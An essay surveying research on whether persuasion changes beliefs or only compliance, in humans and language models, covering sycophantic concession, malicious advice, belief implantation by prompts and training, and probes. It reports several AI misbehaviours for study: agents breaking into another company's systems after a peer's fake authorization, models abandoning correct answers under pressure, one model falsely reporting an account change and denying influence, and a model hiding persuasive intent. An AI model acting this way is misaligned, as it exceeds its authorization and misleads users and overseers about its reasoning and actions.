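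Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included a group that received no message. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, they chose to donate £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice.

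None of these differences was statistically significant. Based on the published test, the effect of AI advice on giving, compared with no advice, was probably between a decrease of about £10 and an increase of about £1. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large increase in giving, but it can't rule out a sizeable decrease.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. But people can find a message convincing without changing their minds. Someone who is told that her plan is good, for example, may find this very convincing and then carry out the plan. The AI endorsed what the participant was doing, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors.

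This experiment is also a weak test of persuasion, because the researchers didn't tell either kind of advisor to push for a larger donation. If advisors aren't urging an action, it's unclear what would count as success under either definition. Only the people who received advice began by stating how much they planned to give, so advice wasn't the only difference between them and the group without advice. As in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, recording an answer may have made people less likely to change it.

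### Actions tied to opinions by the design

Some experiments link their measures of attitude and action by design. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. The researchers compared it with a set of cards that also argued for one side, so their baseline was another persuasive message.

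On policy, the model changed opinions and petition signing more than the cards did, but not donations. On investment, it changed opinions and how many people staked a bonus. On health, it changed some opinions but had no significant effect on either action.

Neither task, however, cleanly tests whether people do what a message urges. In the policy task, participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so someone who still disagreed with the model could not sign a petition for the model's side just to be agreeable. In the investment task, participants could stake their bonus on whatever mix of funds they had settled on, so a person who rejected the model's advice and backed her own choice counted as having acted.

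The result can also depend on which action researchers measure. In an online shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a model promoted one freely, and 41% did when the model was instructed to hide its persuasive intent. Participants could then keep their product or take cash. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the condition, and those differences weren't significant. A researcher who looked only at sales would have missed the instructions' large effect on product choice.

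### From intentions to vaccinations

Psychologists studied the gap between what people think and what they do long before chatbots existed, mostly by asking about intentions. People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, and McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. But Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that this doesn't show how much behaviour would change if someone changed the intention. A third factor may cause both. For example, a commuter may intend to take the tunnel, and then take it, because they have a parcel to drop off there.

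*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

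The second petition study showed the reverse, with a larger effect on signing (at least 0.39 standard deviations) than on support (0.15). Support for a cause is less closely tied to action than an intention is, and participants could sign within minutes, before they had time to forget or change their minds.

Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which intentions had clearly risen. Selecting for significant results tends to exaggerate the effect selected for, so the rise in intentions is probably overstated. The selection also means we can't tell from their average how often a message changes behaviour without changing intentions.

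Two recent vaccination trials show both kinds of mismatch. In Hong Kong, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, gave South Asian residents a scripted chatbot that covered both vaccines and helped with booking. The control group had to wait for it. Three months after the programme ended, the results were:

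| Vaccine | Extra gain in confidence rating | Vaccinated, chatbot group | Vaccinated, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1.62 | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| COVID-19 | 1.61 | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Confidence in the two vaccines rose by almost exactly the same amount, but the influenza vaccination rate was 66 points higher with the chatbot, while the COVID-19 rate was less than 2 points higher. A smaller gain in confidence therefore doesn't explain the smaller difference in COVID-19 vaccination. Intentions to get the COVID-19 vaccine also rose significantly at first.

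*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that randomly assigned 180 school classes, so that some parents could use a chatbot about the HPV vaccine and others received only the usual local promotion. Families in most of China pay for this vaccine themselves. After two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, which parents could still cancel.

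Parents in the chatbot group also learned more about the vaccine and got better at spotting rumours. But their willingness to vaccinate their daughters didn't rise compared with the other group's, even though the researchers classed every parent who had booked or vaccinated as willing. More than 70% of parents had been willing from the start, so the chatbot could have produced all the extra bookings by prompting parents who were already willing. A review that included only experiments in which intentions rose would have left this trial out.

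## Belief change and compliance in language models

A chatbot can get parents to book a vaccination without improving their opinion of the vaccine. Similarly, a message might change what a language model says or does without changing what it believes. To show this, researchers first have to decide what would count as a belief in a model.

### Answers, dispositions and probes

If a model says a bridge is open, a user insists that it's closed, and the model then says it's closed, the model may have revised its belief or may only be complying. The simplest proposal is that a model believes whatever it says. This makes belief change easy to measure, but it counts every such reversal as a change in belief, even in a model that tells all users what they want to hear.

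A second proposal treats belief as a disposition to act as if something were true. Ward and colleagues (2023) gave a formal version in "Honesty Is the Best Policy". Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a war game. A defender is strong or weak, and a possible attacker sees only whether the defender retreats. If a weak defender stands firm and the attacker holds back, the attacker is acting as it would against a strong defender, so it falsely believes the defender is strong. The definition refers only to behaviour, so it can be applied to programs as well as people.

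The definition also excludes some compliance. A commuter who would take the tunnel to please her passenger, even if she could see that the bridge was open, doesn't count as believing that the bridge is closed. But a weak suspicion can meet the definition just as a firm belief can. A commuter who thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the bridge is closed might take the tunnel. She would also take it if she saw a barrier across the bridge, but she would take the bridge if she saw traffic moving on it. By the definition, she believes the bridge is closed, although she thinks it is probably open. On this proposal, a change across many decisions with different stakes would be good evidence of belief revision.

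A third proposal is to measure belief using the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Under this proposal, a message has changed the model's belief if the probe classifies "the bridge is closed" as false before the message and as true after it.

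A probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training sentences. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that two existing methods failed on changes as basic as negating a sentence. Persuasion adds another difficulty, because the activations will also reflect that someone has just claimed the bridge is closed. A researcher could check for this with a message that mentions the same claim but attributes it to someone who is always wrong. If the probe's reading changes just as much, the probe is probably detecting the mention rather than a belief.

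### Bad advice that got bad ratings

In the October 2026 version of their study, Robinson and colleagues report that malicious advice cut the average success rate of six models by 40.6 percentage points, which looks like compliance on a large scale. The advisor, GPT-5, had the correct answer and was required to give reasons in a sentence or two rather than just ask for trust. For one set of classic-car listings, GPT-5 praised a convertible at half the price of its rivals when giving malicious advice, but called the same price a reason for caution when giving helpful advice.

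The researchers then asked the models to rate the value of following the advice, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), before seeing the result. The average rating was −0.473 for malicious advice and 0.537 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but followed it out of naive trust.

If so, the models resemble the obliging commuter, who turns off even though she thinks her passenger is wrong, but the ratings don't establish this. The acting model was instructed to reply with its choice alone, while the rating question directed it to the merits of the advice, so it may not have judged the advice until it was asked to rate it. Similarly, someone who signs a contract unread, and calls it a bad deal when a friend makes her read it, didn't sign against her own judgement, because she hadn't yet formed one.

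It is also unclear whether the model giving the rating had seen the advisor's argument. If it hadn't, the low rating shows only how it judged the action before the attempt to persuade it. The convinced commuter would also have rated the tunnel poorly before she heard the news.

Averages can hide a third possibility, that the models followed bad advice mainly when they rated it well. In the online listings task, malicious advice lowered success by 46.1 points, and the models rated it −0.477 on average. That average could result if about 52% of the ratings were 0 and the rest were −1. The advice could then have spoiled only choices where the model saw nothing wrong with it.

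A better test would show a model the advice, then ask it to rate the advice and make a choice in the same conversation. If the model rated the advice badly but still followed it, it would be complying against its own stated judgement. If it rated the advice badly and didn't follow it, its earlier mistakes probably came from not evaluating the advice at all. A high rating would suggest that the advice had convinced it. Researchers would also need to run the test without the rating question to see how much the question changed the choice.

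A model's written reasoning can help distinguish belief change from compliance, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm. Another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent then reasoned that authorization had arrived, and ran the code. If its reasoning is taken at face value, the message changed its belief about whether it had permission, and its objection to unauthorized harm didn't need to change. But the reasoning might also have been an excuse for going along with the group.

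### Two ways to stop a model following bad advice

Robinson and colleagues tried to fix the problem by separating the evaluation from the choice. Their procedure asks one copy of the model which action the advisor wants, a second to rate that action without seeing the advice, and a third what it would do with no advisor. It then takes the advised action only if λ, an estimate of the advisor's usefulness, is higher than τ, an estimate of the model's own ability. Each rating v updates λ. If λ starts at 0.5, then with the researchers' settings a first positive rating changes it to

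λ = 0.5 + 0.25v²,

and a negative rating lowers it by the same amount. For a model with τ = 0.7, advice rated 0.537 raises λ only to 0.57, so the procedure rejects it. A first piece of advice would need a rating of about 0.9 to get through.

With this procedure, the models succeeded 66.9% of the time under malicious advice and 73.9% under helpful advice, compared with 71.2% without an advisor. The procedure therefore protected them largely by making them act as if they had no advisor. That may be sensible when the advisor can't be trusted, but it doesn't show that the models already knew the advice was bad when they followed it.

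The researchers also warned the models that the advice might be manipulative and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. This raised success by 18.1 points when the advice was malicious and lowered it by 15.6 points when it was helpful. The warning seems to have made the models less willing to take advice in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

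### Conceding to the right people

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured models' willingness to concede separately from their ability to tell good challenges from bad. They asked seven models questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way four times. A simulated user then told the model it was wrong and pushed another answer, which was incorrect if the model had been right and correct if it had been wrong.

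Write H for the share of correct challenges to which the model concedes, and F for the share of incorrect ones. The researchers used two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when a model concedes more readily to correct challenges than to incorrect ones. Bias, c, is negative when the model concedes easily and positive when it is stubborn. Three invented models show how they differ:

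| Model | Concedes when user is right (H) | Concedes when user is wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Yielding | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Agreeable | 84% | 84% | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The yielding model gives up three times as many correct answers as the careful one because it changes its answers more readily, although it distinguishes valid from invalid challenges about as well. The agreeable model accepts as many valid corrections as the careful one, but only because it accepts most challenges of any kind.

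Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small models from Mistral had a d′ below 0.9 and conceded easily. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in 96% to 100% of conversations, which is too close to the ceiling to estimate d′ or c reliably. When a neutral message only asked Llama to double-check, it changed 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure caused most of the changes.

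The users claimed expertise, repeated themselves or named a textbook but gave no arguments, so a model could tell good challenges from bad mainly by working through the question again. Naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede. Four became worse at telling good challenges from bad, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

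The d′ scores may somewhat overstate how well the models distinguish correct challenges from incorrect ones. Basta and colleagues had to use different questions for the two kinds of challenge, because a model can't be both right and wrong about the same question. If models hold their wrong answers less firmly than their right ones, they will concede more often to correct users even without re-examining their answers. The double-checking results suggest that models do hold wrong answers less firmly, since they changed between 3% and 40% of their wrong answers but between 0% and 21% of their right ones.

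d′ doesn't separate belief revision from compliance. A model that sincerely accepted whatever users told it would have a d′ near zero and a negative c, and so would a model that never believed them but always gave in. A high d′ is better evidence of belief revision, because compliance alone wouldn't make a model favour users who were right.

Basta and colleagues also asked the models whether the user's message had changed their answer. Most said it had, but Mistral's Ministral 8B denied the user's influence 30.5% of the time after giving up a correct answer. The researchers treat these results cautiously because people who checked the classifications often disagreed, and some models seem to have misunderstood which message the question referred to.

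### Conceding an answer and changing an account

In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents. Their instructions allowed them to change an account's email address only if the system reported that it had verified the user. Simulated users asked for the change, using largely the same kinds of pressure.

Five of the seven models never broke this rule in 960 conversations each with unverified users. They included Llama, which had given up almost every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke it, mostly when users claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but in 20% of the conversations with verified users it said it had changed the address when it hadn't.

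The two experiments do not show that Llama conceded answers in the first without believing them, because they concerned different facts. The support agent could see the verification report and had a written rule to follow, whereas the question-answering model had nothing to consult. A test of transfer, in which Llama does a new task that depends on an answer it conceded, would help to show whether it believed that answer. For example, if Llama had conceded that a medicine was safe for children, researchers could then ask it to write a dosing guide for a school nurse.

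An instruction to change answers only for good reasons had much the same effect as Robinson and colleagues' warning. When users claimed authority, Llama conceded to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of correct challenges, down from 99%. By the formulas, c rose from about −2.1 to 0.8, while d′ rose only from about 0.4 to 0.9. The starting values of both are unreliable because the initial rates were so close to 100%.

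### An offer with the arithmetic shown

Changing the stakes can help show whether a belief is behind a choice, as changing the length of the commuter's detour did. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with language models as both persuader and recipient. The test adapts Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of the prosecutor and the judge to everyday conversations.

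In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. Bob gains 1 unit if it works and loses 5 if it fails. He puts the probability of success at 0.8, so he expects to lose 0.2 units and says no. He should accept only if the probability is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose Alice tells him that she always recommends the method when it will work, and recommends it 30% of the time when it won't. If he believes her, her recommendation raises his probability to

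0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93,

and his expected gain to 0.58 units.

The researchers had the persuader either show this kind of calculation or make the same case in everyday language. They compared both with a simple appeal that didn't use the theory, and multiplied the possible loss by various amounts. Some of the acceptance rates were:

| Possible loss | Calculation shown | Everyday language | Simple appeal |
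|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Original | 96% | 58% | 15% |
| 1.5 times the original | 90% | 56% | 10% |
| 3 times the original | 31% | 50% | 12% |

With Alice's figures, a recipient who believed the calculation would accept at 1.5 times the original loss, where the threshold is 0.88, and refuse at 3 times, where it is 0.94. The calculation column shows roughly that pattern, although the scenarios had different figures. Acceptance of the everyday version hardly changed when the loss tripled. He and colleagues suggest that this version changed beliefs more. If about half of the recipients had become almost certain of success, tripling the loss wouldn't have put them off. But the rates would also stay flat if about half accepted for reasons unrelated to their chances, so acceptance rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

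Even if the recipients really changed their beliefs, they might not have had good reason to. The law obliges Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to report his results, but nothing obliges Alice to keep to her stated 30%. If she would recommend the method whatever the truth, her recommendation should leave Bob's probability at 0.8. He et al. acknowledge that one message can't make such a promise fully credible, but they hope that a promise admitting some dishonesty is more believable than one claiming none.

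In another test, they altered the arithmetic, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing both parts. Recipients who knew the theory accepted 80% of offers with correct calculations, 56% with incorrect ones, and 75% with similar-looking calculations that were irrelevant to the decision. For recipients who didn't know the theory, the rates were 55%, 26% and 47%. Incorrect arithmetic clearly lowered acceptance, so the recipients weren't just responding to the presence of numbers. But irrelevant arithmetic did nearly as well as correct arithmetic, and with 100 scenarios per rate, the gaps of 5 and 8 points could be due to chance. As with the filler that Zhao and colleagues substituted for reasoning, much of the effect seems to have come from something other than the argument's content.

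### Asking again after every message

A model's reply to a persuader can be misleading. The model may politely reject an argument and then answer the next question as if the argument were true, or it may agree only for the sake of the conversation. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, therefore checked six models' answers separately after each of up to four misleading messages. They asked for only a yes or no and read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to its first word. They left this check out of the later conversation so that it couldn't affect what the model did next.

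This shows when an answer changes. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, gave up a correct answer on about 96% of the questions, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini did so on about 28%, and usually took longer. An immediate change looks more like compliance than a gradual one does, but it isn't proof, because a single sentence can also convince someone, as it did the commuter.

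In a second version, the models also stated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had started at about 4.2 on average and fell round by round before the change. This pattern is consistent with gradual belief revision, but a model that states an answer to please someone can state its confidence for the same reason. Huang and colleagues suspect that stated confidence is only loosely connected to anything stable inside the model.

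Asking for confidence also changed how often the models gave in. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, they became easier to mislead on average. With a system prompt about confirmation bias, GPT-4o-mini's resistance on general-knowledge questions fell from 85.3% to 36.1%. Without such a prompt, Mistral 7B became 36 points more resistant on the same questions. Asking for an assessment evidently can change how a model responds, so the ratings that Robinson and colleagues collected may not describe models that weren't asked for one.

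Kelman could question his students again a week or more later, away from the speaker, but a model answering a separate check still has the whole persuasive conversation in its context. Starting a new conversation would remove the persuader, but unless the system has some form of memory, it would also remove everything the persuader said. The model would then return to its original answer whether it had been convinced or had only gone along with the persuader. A message can have a lasting effect only if it is stored somehow, for example by training the model on it.

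### Cakes baked at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared false beliefs that came from a prompt with false beliefs that came from training. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. One method used the best of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. Another trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

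They then measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. They tested whether the claim affected tasks that never mention it. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the belief should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of what a bakery spends on repairs. They also tested whether the belief survived scrutiny, by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, and by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally as it represents true statements.

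Prompting and training both worked well on the tasks, except with the most implausible claims. A model with the right system prompt consistently acted as if cakes should be baked at 450°F, so a researcher who watched only its actions would have concluded that it believed this. But the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, and probes could still distinguish it from genuine knowledge. Most of the beliefs from training survived the challenges and resembled genuine knowledge when probed, though those that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile.

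The prompted models seem to resemble the obliging commuter, who acts on a claim without accepting it. *Persuasion Propagation* assigned beliefs to agents by telling them what they believed. Such a prompt may well likewise change an agent's work without giving it more than a shallow belief.

But a challenge is also a message, so a model that gives way may be returning to what it believed all along, or complying with the latest speaker regardless of what it believed. To check for this kind of compliance, a researcher can challenge true facts in the same way. If the model defends the real baking temperature but abandons the implanted one, general agreeableness can't explain the difference.

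### Whether models have beliefs to change

Some people think it is a mistake to look for belief behind a model's compliance. In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. If a model has no beliefs, it can't say one thing while believing another, so it makes sense to record only changes of answer, as Zhao and colleagues did.

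A model's reports about changes of mind can also depend on the role it is given. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models posts from Change My View, each paired with a reply that had or hadn't changed the poster's mind. When the models played the poster, their verdicts agreed only slightly with those of the real posters. When they judged the same replies as outside observers, all eight became less likely to say that a reply would change the poster's mind. A sceptic could reasonably ask whose belief such an answer describes.

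Levinstein and Herrmann reply that training a system to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. Evolution selected animals for reproducing, and some of them developed beliefs. Whether a particular model has beliefs therefore has to be tested by experiment.

Some messages change only a model's answer to the person pressing it. Others also change what it tells the next person who asks, the code it writes and the estimates it makes, and those changes persist when someone tries to talk the model out of them. This difference matters for predicting what the model will do next, whether or not the second kind of change is called a change in belief.

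The sceptic has a better case when tests give conflicting results. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to whether the model believed the law. People can be just as inconsistent. A gambler may explain correctly that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and then bet on tails because the last five came up heads.
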